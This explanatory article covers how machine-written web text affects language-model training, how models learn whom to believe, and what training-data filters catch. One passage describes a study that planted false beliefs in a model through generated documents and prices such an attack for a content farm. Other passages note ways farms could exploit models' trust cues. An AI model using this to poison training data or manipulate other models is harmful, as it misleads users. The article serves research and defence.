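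A little original data prevents most of the loss in the bell curve example. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original curve, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of its original value.

### The experiment that drew attention to collapse

The paper by Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* was the first prominent demonstration of collapse in language models. The team further trained OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original.

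Training on real Wikipedia articles lowered the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. In one series of runs, later generations of the model trained only on generated text and got worse at predicting real text, although they still learned part of the task. In another series, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the decline was minor.

Later models produced more phrases to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also produced some text that the first model would never have generated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Penalizing repeated phrases made later generations even worse, so repetition alone doesn't explain the decline.

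The experiment's design made collapse more likely than it would be on the web. The team generated text with beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the most probable ones, whereas chatbots normally choose words with some randomness. Beam search therefore tends to remove unusual wording before the next model can train on it. The generated text also came from a single line of models, and in the first series it completely replaced the human text.

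### Adding text instead of replacing it

New pages on the web don't erase old ones from Common Crawl's archive. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared adding model-written text to earlier data with replacing that data. They first trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. In each round, a model generated a new collection of the same size, and the team trained a new model either on that collection alone or on it and all the earlier data.

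When new text replaced old, loss on the original kind of story rose from round to round. When the team kept all the text, loss stayed level or fell. Keeping everything also gives later models more text to train on, so the team tested growing amounts of purely generated text. Loss still rose, though more slowly, which shows that the original data helped, not just the larger amount of text.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment doesn't show that this approach would preserve the variety of human writing.

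Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyzed linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round adds T examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². The first model's error is

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

If each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is nE₁. If the data accumulates, the error is

$$E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1.$$

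The newest batch is the whole dataset in round 1, half of it in round 2 and 1/i of it in round i, so its noise has less influence each round. Error depends on the square of that influence, which gives a factor of 1/i². The table shows the error as a multiple of E₁.

| Data used in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest generated batch | 10 | 100 |
| Only generated data, in growing amounts | About 2.9 | About 5.2 |
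| Original data and all generated batches | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The generated data increased the error, even though that error has a limit. With generated batches, it is 63% higher than E₁, so the developer would have done better to stop after the first batch. If all 100 batches had been real, the error would have fallen to roughly a hundredth of E₁, assuming T is much larger than d.

Accumulation also worked less well for one type of image model. Its error kept rising slowly, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

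### Errors that more data does not remove

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues argue that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Their theory concerns regression on a mix of real and synthetic examples. They assume that the synthetic share stays fixed and that the rule behind the synthetic answers differs from the true rule by an amount that doesn't shrink with more data.

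Suppose human-written pages correctly recommend watering a plant every 21 days, while machine-written pages recommend 11 days on average. If 20% of the pages are machine-written, a model that learns the overall average will answer 19 days. Adding more pages in the same proportions won't correct this two-day error. In general, if p is the machine-written share and δ is the average difference between the two kinds of pages, the expected squared error is at least p²δ².

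With a machine-written share of 1%, the remaining error would be only a tenth of a day. The individual errors also have to be in the same direction, since scattered errors would cancel out. Language models give each possible answer a probability instead of averaging them, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. But Krestnikov's math experiments showed a similar pattern, with models much more robust to random errors than to consistent ones.

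The two theories are compatible because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser's team asks whether error keeps growing over many generations, while Dohmatob's team asks whether more data still improves a model. The second question is more relevant to a model builder deciding whether to keep machine-written pages.

### Models that train on each other's output

Text on the web comes from many models, which may know different things. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested this situation by further training two copies of the same finished model. One copy's private data was science questions, and the other's was grade-school math problems. Both also trained on a shared collection of books.

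In each later round, both models generated text, and each then trained on a mixture of its original data and text from both models. The table shows losses for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters after 15 rounds (lower is better).

| Model and test | At the start | No generated text | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Math model on math | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
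| Science model on math | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Math model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training text was generated, each model got much better at the other's subject and lost almost nothing on its own. Generated text can therefore carry useful information from data that a model has never seen. When all the training text was generated, the math model became clearly worse at math. Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter model and with three models training together.

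The models also became more alike. On science prompts, the similarity of their answers rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the text was generated, but fell to 0.70 without generated text. (A score of 1 would mean that the answers had the same embeddings.)

This experiment resembles the web more closely than training a single model on its own output does, but it probably overstates the benefit of farm pages. The models wrote their text in response to prompts from the private datasets, so it was very close to the test questions. Content farms choose subjects for their advertising income, and their articles may add little to what a new model has already learned.

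The web shows some signs of the same loss of variety. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written and machine-assisted websites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites. They did not find a significant link between the amount of machine-written text and more uniform writing styles. The study measured web pages, so it doesn't show that models trained on them have become less varied.

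### Synthetic text that laboratories make on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with pages from the DataComp-LM project that had passed basic filters and duplicate removal, but not the strict quality filter. They had Llama 3.3 70B identify each page's purpose, plan a better version and write it. They then scored the rewrites with a quality classifier and kept the top tenth.

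They trained models on the best original pages, the best rewrites, or both. The table shows average scores on DataComp-LM's 22 tasks, where 0 again means no better than random guessing.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best tenth of the rewrites | 27.0 | 31.7 | Not reported |
| Both, in equal amounts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
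| Both, 60% original and 40% rewritten | Not reported | 37.5 | Not reported |
| Best tenth of twice as many original pages | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

Models trained only on rewrites were worse than models trained on original pages, but models trained on a mixture of the two were better. Adding rewrites also meant that the models saw each text fewer times. To separate this effect from the benefit of the rewrites, the models in the last row were trained with the same amount of new original text instead of rewrites. For the largest model, the extra original pages raised the score by 0.5 points and the rewrites raised it by 2.5.

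About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages that had originally missed the cutoff. One of these pages was nonsense containing the search phrase "insert excel into onenote", which Llama rewrote as clear instructions with three methods. The page supplied little more than a topic, so the instructions must have come from Llama's training.

The largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 32.6 to 44.7. Much of this gain may come from Llama 3.3, which has ten times as many parameters as that model and could pass on knowledge missing from the original pages. The synthetic text might also contain test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked a separate set of rewritten pages and found ten-word overlaps with benchmarks in at most 0.057% of documents. That makes widespread copying unlikely in such text, though the check can't detect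 reworded questions.

### Why rewrites may help when farm filler does not

The best-tested difference between laboratory synthetic data and farm pages is control over the mixture. A laboratory knows which texts are synthetic and can decide how many to use, while a dataset builder who collects farm pages has to rely on a detector to identify synthetic text. Nguyen, like Gerstgrasser and Vu, found that generated text did worse on its own than alongside original data.

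The way a model produces the text also matters. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method with one that rephrases mediocre pages in the style of Wikipedia. The smallest model scored 28.9 when trained on the best original pages alone, 28.5 when the rephrased pages were added, and 29.9 when Nguyen and colleagues' rewrites were added instead. The differences are small, but they suggest that good grammar and a tidy format aren't enough to make rewritten pages useful for training.

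Two other differences may also matter. The team discarded nine-tenths of the rewrites, whereas a farm owner has little reason to discard an article that might earn money. The model that wrote the text was also much larger than the models trained on it. Nguyen and colleagues did not report results for unfiltered rewrites or for a weaker writing model, so their experiments can't separate these effects. A farm owner can also use a strong model, but a company training the strongest model so far has no stronger one to write its training text.

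Cost is unlikely to be an important difference. Generating 100 billion tokens took about 88,000 hours on one type of Nvidia processor. At an assumed $2 an hour, each rewrite that survived the filter would cost about a cent, compared with two cents for the Leafwise article.

Fact-checking doesn't distinguish the two either, because Nguyen's team did not check the rewrites. Their largest model improved on tests of truthfulness and general knowledge, so the rewrites probably did not introduce many false claims, but those tests are weak evidence about errors on obscure subjects. The team prompted Llama to keep useful details from the original page, so a rewritten Leafwise article could still contain the wrong watering schedule.

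Rewriting can also remove signs that a page is spam. One page about surgery without blood transfusions had Serbian phrases such as "holter ekg cena beograd" (the price of a heart monitor test in Belgrade) in the middle of its English sentences. The rewrite dropped the phrases but kept the medical claims and added new ones. A filter run afterward would have only a fluent article on surgery to check, so builders should check for spam before rewriting.

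### Do newer snapshots make worse models?

Another way to look for harm is to train models on web snapshots from different years. Hugging Face describes such an experiment in *FineWeb*, an online report on the corpus it built. After basic filtering and duplicate removal, the company trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 snapshots, using a different random sample of 27 billion tokens for each model.

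Some snapshots produced much better models than others. To see whether machine-written text might have contributed, the company counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply, which suggests that newer snapshots contain more machine-written text. Models trained on the last few snapshots still did well.

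This is evidence that machine-written text did not do severe harm at the levels present at the time, but it does not show that such text helped. Snapshots also differ in which sites the crawler visited and what people were writing about. Hugging Face looked for changes in the most common web addresses and for benchmark questions in the text, but could not explain the differences between snapshots.

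The newest snapshots in the experiment were from early 2024. Based on the growth rates Visokay's team estimated, about 5–7% of usable pages then contained machine-written text, a much smaller share than now. The models were also small and trained on little text, and the company warns that larger training runs might give different results.

Average benchmark scores could miss early collapse, which affects rare subjects first. To detect it, a builder could take a 2026 snapshot and train one model after removing the pages that a detector flags, and another after removing the same number of randomly chosen pages, matched by subject and length to keep the two corpora otherwise similar. Questions about obscure plants would test for early collapse better than questions about well-known facts, such as the capital of France.

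## How models learn whom to believe

A dataset builder who can't remove every content farm page could still limit the harm by training the model to rely less on unreliable publishers. This is difficult in ordinary pretraining because the model often sees an article without its URL or byline. Some researchers have tested remedies during pretraining, and others have trained finished models further. Many more have only put conflicting documents in a finished model's prompt, which shows how a chatbot handles search results but not what a model learns from its training data.

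### Guessing the source from the style

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) argue in *The SMeL Test* that a model pretrained without metadata has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. These features are somewhat informative, because news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts look different even without a web address and probably differ in average accuracy too.

Content farms that imitate news or reference style make style a less useful clue to accuracy. Suppose careful publishers wrote 900 pages about houseplants, 95% of which are right, and farms added 2,100 pages in the same style, half of which are right. A model trained with the pages' web addresses could learn both rates. A model that had only the style to go on could learn only the overall rate, (855 + 1,050)/3,000, or 63.5%. It would rely too much on the farm pages and too little on the careful ones.

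Machine-written imitations of reputable documents can also make an already trained model treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that supported one false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the 24 claims they tested was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The trained models usually applied such claims in related tasks, and mostly kept to them even when told that they had just been trained on something false. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were much less stable.

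A content farm paying two cents per article would spend $800 on 40,000 documents. But in this experiment, one claim filled half of the training text, a share no farm could reach in pretraining. The variety of the documents was also a key reason for the effect, so the result doesn't show how much the reputable formats contributed.

### Adding the address in pretraining

Metadata conditioning gives the model the address that extraction removed. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a simple version. For each document, the software takes the domain name from the stored web address and writes it above the text, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads this line before it predicts the document, but the training program masks the line, which means that it leaves the line's tokens out of the loss. If a is the address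 line and the document has n tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid a, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The only difference from ordinary pretraining is the a. In early trials, models that also had to predict the address scored slightly lower.

The software leaves the addresses out for the last 10% of training because users rarely type an address above a question, and a model trained only with addresses does badly without one. On a set of hard science questions, such a model scored 28.8 when tested without an address, compared with 42.7 for an ordinary model.

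Gao and colleagues pretrained models with 1.6 billion parameters on text from the DataComp-LM project.

| Pretraining method | Training tokens | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, on text that a quality classifier preferred | 160 billion | 56.0 |
| Ordinary, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| With addresses | 160 billion | 56.7 |

The model trained with web addresses matched one trained on 50% more text. The one-point gain comes from single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain it, because the method also helped at three other model sizes and on two other corpora.

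The model also learned what kind of text to expect from a web address. On a test of everyday knowledge without solved examples in the prompt, it scored 54.7 with no address, 53.6 with the address of the anonymous forum 4chan and 60.9 with a trivia site's address. When the team put invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com above the questions, the model's average over all ten tests rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while an ordinary model gained only 0.1 points. The model had presumably learned to use the words in an address, which suggests that a content farm could benefit from a domain name that sounds like a reference site's.

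Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes in experiments and concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Space Daily's invented experts would therefore be in the same group as its earlier reporting.

### Which labels help?

Two later studies tested other labels on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), compared full web addresses with quality scores and with labels for topic and format. Only full addresses helped. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The team could not reproduce the benefit that Gao and colleagues had reported, possibly because its data, models and testing software were different.

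The gain also depended on the prompt. With five solved examples before each question, the model trained with addresses scored 47.8 and the ordinary model 46.7. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that the quality scores in the earlier study had been too coarse. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational each page is, but its rounded scores take only three values in the corpus. The team kept one more digit and replaced the fixed list of topics and formats with free-form descriptions written by a language model. The table shows average scores on nine tests, with five solved examples in the prompt.

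| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 |
| Quality score with one more digit | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 |

The three labels that helped gave only small gains, but each label's average comes from three runs, which makes the gains more convincing. Adding both the address and the finer quality score gave no lasting benefit over ordinary pretraining.

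A full web address often includes the subject of the page, as in "wiki/Metadata", so some of its benefit may come from giving the model the topic. The quality score measures educational value, not accuracy, and the tests cover general knowledge and reasoning. The results therefore show that labels can help a model learn from text, but they do not show that the model learns fewer false claims from unreliable sites.

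News text provides slightly more direct evidence about sources. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of questions whose right answer depends on the country, found that keeping information about a text's origin during pretraining gives a modest but consistent benefit beyond what a model gains from seeing it in the prompt. The study attributes most of this benefit to the web address, which can reveal both the country and the outlet.

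At least one large released model, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), was trained with such labels. Its developers put each document's type, language, domain and source before its text. They first trained the model to predict the labels as well as the text, then masked the labels later in training. Their stated reason for adding the labels was efficiency, since text is easier to predict when its type is known in advance.

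### Learning to rely on a label

The source token in the earlier experiment marked facts that recurred. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can learn that a label marks true statements. The experiment fine-tuned a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, so this is not a pretraining result either.

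The team gave famous people random aliases and wrote statements that linked each alias to a name. Every statement began with one of two tags, also random strings. If a statement with the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the training questions about xyz had answers that fit her, such as "queen". Statements with the unreliable tag named the wrong person, so the answers did not fit the person named.

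In a second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, without any questions. A third of the statements had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one and a third had a new tag. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their statements had the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. It had learned to predict both sets of statements equally well, so the difference came from making more use of the statements with the reliable tag, not from memorizing them better.

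The difference was small, and one result doesn't fit the explanation. When the team asked for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on the statements with the new tag. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one. The data was also artificial, and no web address predicts whether a page is true as consistently as these tags did.

A source's good record can also lead a model to use its false statements. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model used false statements with that tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. If real addresses work the same way, a content farm that buys a respected site gains influence over any model trained on pages labeled with their addresses.

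### Choosing between documents in a prompt

The remaining tests of source preference concern only finished models that read documents in a prompt. Nothing the models read there changes their parameters.

For *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert gave 13 open models pairs of tables that conflicted on one detail of an invented person, place or thing. Each table came with an invented source, such as a government agency or a newspaper. They measured how much the sources changed the probability of an answer. For example, if a model gives an answer a 50% probability without sources, and 60% when that answer comes from a newspaper and the conflicting one from a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 10 percentage points.

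Overall, the models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. The newspapers did not exist, so a name like "The Springfield Herald" was enough to gain this advantage. A content farm that poses as a local newspaper could gain it too.

Repetition outweighed the preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched from the government's version to that user's, with an average shift of 30 points. Showing a table from each of two different users shifted the models by 34 points, but naming both users above a single table shifted them by only 6. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. A chatbot that retrieves both the Leafwise article and the rival's copy could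 make the same mistake, so its developer has reason to remove near-duplicates from search results as well as from training data.

Further training can reduce the effect of repetition. The team trained one small model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and told it to consider the sources' credibility. In a comparison between a government source and repeated text with no source, this reduced this effect by 79% and kept 73% of the original preference.

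### Failing to ignore a bad source

Even a model that ranks sources sensibly may use a bad one when it has nothing better. Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this with generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction, and each came with a matching web address. The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and included irrelevant web pages as distractions.

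The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable source was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable source was an imitation of The New York Times.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Choose the newspaper when the two disagree | 28.3% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 8.0% |
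| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 45.7% | 10.0% | 41.5% | 56.2% |

The models could usually pick the better source (second row), but this ability did little to stop them from repeating a bad one (first row). That is the more worrying result for obscure subjects, where a farm page may be the only one a search finds.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail into each. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the generated documents to 28.8% on these pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the real articles were harder because their styles were more alike, and content farms also try to match the style of reliable sites.

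### Reliability and popularity

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models distinguish between real news outlets. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, pairs questions that have a numerical answer with 132 outlets of varying popularity and reliability. The reliability scores combine several existing ratings.

The model first answers a question on its own. The prompt then says that a certain outlet gave a different or identical figure, and asks what the model thinks now. The outlet's figure is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, 1, 2 or 3. With P for the model's first answer, T for the truth and C for the outlet's claim, the benefit of adopting the claim is

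$$I = |P-T| - |C-T|.$$

If the truth is 20 and the model first says 15, a claim of 20 has a benefit of 5, while a claim of 40 has a benefit of −15. A discerning model should change its answer more when the benefit is high and when the outlet is reliable.

Across 13 models and almost 670,000 trials, how much models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. When two outlets made the same claim, models changed their answers more for the more reliable one just 51–52% of the time. Models that started with a wrong answer moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it (22.1% and 21.3% of all trials).

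Larger and newer models were better at recognizing helpful claims but not at recognizing reliable outlets. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the benefit of a claim, 0.22, but its correlation with reliability was only 0.03. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may be better at recognizing reliable outlets, but the trend in the study gives little reason to expect it.

Missing knowledge explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each outlet before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reliability scores, but the changes in the answers had a correlation of only 0.09 with them. The models therefore had some information about the outlets' reliability but made limited use of it. Two models behaved much the same when the prompt presented the claim as a search result, so the failure probably isn't just sensible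 caution about secondhand claims from a user.

Models can use sources' records of accuracy to decide whom to believe if the prompt includes those records. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models twenty weeks of river forecasts by two invented villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10 times. On new forecasts, every model favored the better forecaster, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. A chatbot's developer could supply similar records for news outlets, but someone would have to compile them.

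The preference for newspapers in *Whose Facts Win?* is compatible with these weak correlations. The models in that study distinguished a newspaper from a social media user, while Learn2Discern tests whether models can distinguish one news outlet from another. A model's knowledge of which outlets are careful therefore offers little protection against a content farm that passes as a news outlet.

### Bylines and authorship

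An outlet's name seems to influence models much more than an author's. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to seven models that read both images and text, and asked whether each article came from a credible news source. They compared well-sourced articles with versions that relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. They divided the effect of each cue, such as the outlet's name, by the effect of the sourcing. A ratio above 1 means the cue mattered more than the sourcing.

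The ratio for the outlet's name ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 and was above 1 in five of the seven models. The ratio for the web domain was above 1 in four. For a named author it ranged from 0.05 to 0.55, so the byline never outweighed the article's content. The question favors this result because it asks about the news source, not the article's claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, though, most models slightly preferred people with academic titles, so "Dr." might make models a little more likely to believe Helen Marsh.

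These experiments all prompted models that had already been trained. Neither they nor the training experiments above measured the effect of training a model on fabricated bylines, so they do not show that invented authors in training data change how much a model trusts a text.

Models learn something about authorship from style. In their work on finer labels, Fan and colleagues trained small classifiers on the numbers that their models compute while reading. These classifiers could tell 13 Guardian authors apart without error from at most the first 100 tokens of an article. The authors may have written about different subjects, which would make the task easier. The result also shows only that the model's internal numbers contain the information, not that the model would name the right author if asked.

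Naming an author may be harder for a model than imitating one. When a byline comes before an article, the model learns to predict the article from the name, but naming the author requires predicting the name from the article. Training on "A is B" often fails to teach a model that "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their models did very poorly at naming the person behind an alias when the training statements gave the name first.

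A model could therefore link Dr. Marsh with plant advice and still credit her article to someone else. The rival's copy gives the same text another author, and the pretraining loss doesn't favor the original byline over the copied one. A builder could put the address after each document, so the model has to predict the source from the text. When Fan and colleagues did this, the average score was 46.8, almost the same as without labels, but their tests did not measure whether the model named sources correctly.

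### Models that name the wrong developer

Models also make mistakes about their own origin, which researchers call identity confusion. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI.

One explanation is that models learn these answers from web pages that other models wrote. A new model's name is unlikely to appear in text written before its release, while chatbot replies that mention OpenAI have been spreading across the web since late 2022. A model that learned from such text would tend to complete "I was developed by" with "OpenAI", unless its developer trained it to say otherwise. GPT-4's answer fits this explanation, because the pages it learned from could describe only earlier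 models. Gemini-Pro's answer also fits if Chinese pages quote Chinese chatbots more often.

Fine-tuning a model on another chatbot's answers would cause the same mistakes, and *Just Ask* favors this explanation. The company iFlytek gave a third explanation after its model Spark directed a user to an OpenAI page. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name, but iFlytek said the similarity came from a common dataset that included OpenAI links.

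Counting the wrong answers that name OpenAI as a model's developer cannot show whether they come from web text or fine-tuning data, because OpenAI's prominence would make its name common in both. A better test would be to pretrain one model with chatbot replies in its corpus and another without them, then fine-tune both the same way. Until someone reports such a test, web text is a plausible but unestablished cause, and an answer naming OpenAI is poor evidence that the model's actual developer copied ChatGPT.

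## What training-data filters remove and what they miss

Dataset builders can try to remove chatbot replies and content-farm pages before training. Open pipelines mostly filter pages by their URL, by the form of their text, or by how closely they resemble a set of good examples. None of these filters checks claims against outside evidence, so they work best on junk that is also badly written.

### Blocked addresses and simple rules

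FineWeb's pipeline starts by blocking a list of addresses, but the list covers only adult sites, so Leafwise Daily would get past it unless its domain used to host pornography. A builder could add known content farms to the list, but an owner with forty sites can easily register another that isn't on it.

The pipeline then applies rules that DeepMind wrote in 2021 for the training data of its model Gopher. These limit things like the number of words and the share of repeated lines. More rules come from the C4 dataset, whose builders dropped every line that didn't end with a punctuation mark or that mentioned JavaScript or a cookie policy. They also dropped whole documents that were very short or contained "lorem ipsum" placeholder text or a curly bracket, which is common in computer code.

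Penedo and colleagues measured how much text the C4 rules remove from a 2019 snapshot. The punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of the tokens, while all the others together removed about 7%. The team decided that 30% was too much to lose and looked for a rule that would remove less.

To find a filter, the team compared more than 50 statistics on two versions of the 2013 snapshot from its duplicate-removal experiment, one of which was clearly worse. Pages on which no more than 12% of the lines ended in punctuation were much more common in the worse version, so the team removed them. Together, this rule and two others, on repeated lines and short lines, removed about 22% of the tokens.

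The following passage is invented filler of the kind that Leafwise Daily might publish:

> Snake plants are popular with busy people, and winter care is important. Heating dries the air in most homes, so the soil loses water faster than you might expect. A cup of water every three days will keep the roots healthy and the leaves strong and green until spring.

The table shows how it does on some of the main rules, counting each paragraph as a line.

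| Rule | Requirement | Sample passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher: length | 50 to 100,000 words | 63 words |
| Gopher: average word length | 3 to 10 characters | 4.3 |
| Gopher: words that contain a letter | At least 80% | 100% |
| Gopher: common words such as "the" and "with" | At least two of a list of eight | Six |
| Gopher: lines ending in an ellipsis | At most 30% | 0% |
| C4: curly brackets or "lorem ipsum" | None | None |
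| FineWeb: lines ending in punctuation | More than 12% | 100% |
| FineWeb: characters in repeated lines | Less than 10% (Gopher's limit is 20%) | 0% |
| FineWeb: lines shorter than 30 characters | Less than 67% | 0% |

The passage passes every test. Changing "days" to "weeks" would correct the advice, but the only value it would change is the average word length, which would rise from 4.30 to 4.32 letters.

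Most real prose passes too. He and Govindan applied Dolma's filter, which uses similar rules, to pages with at least 200 tokens of English text. About 85% of the pages from 2020–2026 passed, compared with 79% of those from October 2014. These figures show that rules about form remove only a small part of the longer text on the web, though they don't separate machine-written pages from human ones.

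### Learned quality classifiers

The classifier from the DataComp-LM project uses fastText, a simple and very fast method. In effect, it gives every word or short phrase a weight, averages the weights on a page and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

where n is the number of words and phrases, $u_i$ is the weight of the i-th one and b is a constant. Training raises the weights of words that are common in the good examples and lowers those of words common in the bad ones. In a 900-word article, a single wrong word has very little influence on the average.

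FineWeb-Edu's scorer is a larger model that judges how educational a page is. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical pages. They then trained the scorer to predict Llama's scores, because running Llama on the whole corpus would have cost far too much.

| | DataComp-LM | FineWeb-Edu |
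|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 400,000 documents | 410,000 web pages |
| Labels | Good: answers to instructions and popular Reddit explanations. Bad: random web pages | Llama's scores for educational value |
| Cutoff | Highest-scoring 10% | A rounded score of at least 3 |
| Text kept | A tenth of the documents that reach this step | 1.3 of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9% |

The decisions FineWeb-Edu's scorer made on the remaining 50,000 pages had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 82%. But the test treated Llama's scores as correct, so it doesn't show how often human readers would agree with the scorer.

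The scorer also uses an underlying model that can process at most 512 tokens at a time. Unless a builder splits up the Leafwise article, its score will depend on less than half of the text.

### Do these classifiers favor machine-written text?

Language models wrote some of the examples of good text used to train these classifiers. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, describes the instruction answers in the training set for DataComp-LM's classifier as synthetic. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another corpus, built using DataComp-LM's classifier and a new classifier trained partly on synthetic text. A classifier trained this way might score machine-written pages higher because they resemble its examples.

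The closest test of this is *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026). The researchers instructed the language model Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, changing only the presentation and keeping the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's scorer rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers from Nvidia were more sensitive to the rewriting. About 6% of the documents had scored 2 or lower on FineWeb-Edu's scale but reached the cutoff of 3 after rewriting. Average scores rose in all 26 subject categories.

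This is good evidence that presentation influences the score, but not of a preference for machine authorship, because a person who rewrote the same pages in the same style might have raised the scores just as much. The rewrites may also have been clearer. The researchers then had three people rate each of 100 documents chosen from those whose scores had changed most. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, which suggests that some of the problem comes from the labels.

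SYNTH is a fully synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In *It's All Training* (2026), an automatic annotator also rated it higher for educational value than several web corpora and a corpus made directly from Wikipedia. Subject matter alone is therefore a less likely explanation for the high rating, but SYNTH uses a selection of important articles and turns them into questions and answers, so the two Wikipedia-based corpora also differ in content and format.

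A document's format clearly affects the score it gets from DataComp-LM's classifier. *Gaperon* reports that the classifier ranked every sampled question from two benchmarks, MMLU and a set of school math problems, in the top 5% of documents. The paper suggests that the classifier gives high scores to a short question followed by a direct answer. Content farms often write in this format because people type questions into search engines. If a builder keeps only the top tenth of a corpus, text that always passes the filter becomes about ten times as common in what remains.

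These experiments suggest that the classifiers give higher scores to text in a tidy, explanatory style, which language models produce easily. They don't show whether training on model-written examples caused this, because none of them compares classifiers that differ only in whether they were trained on such examples.

### Running bad text through the filters

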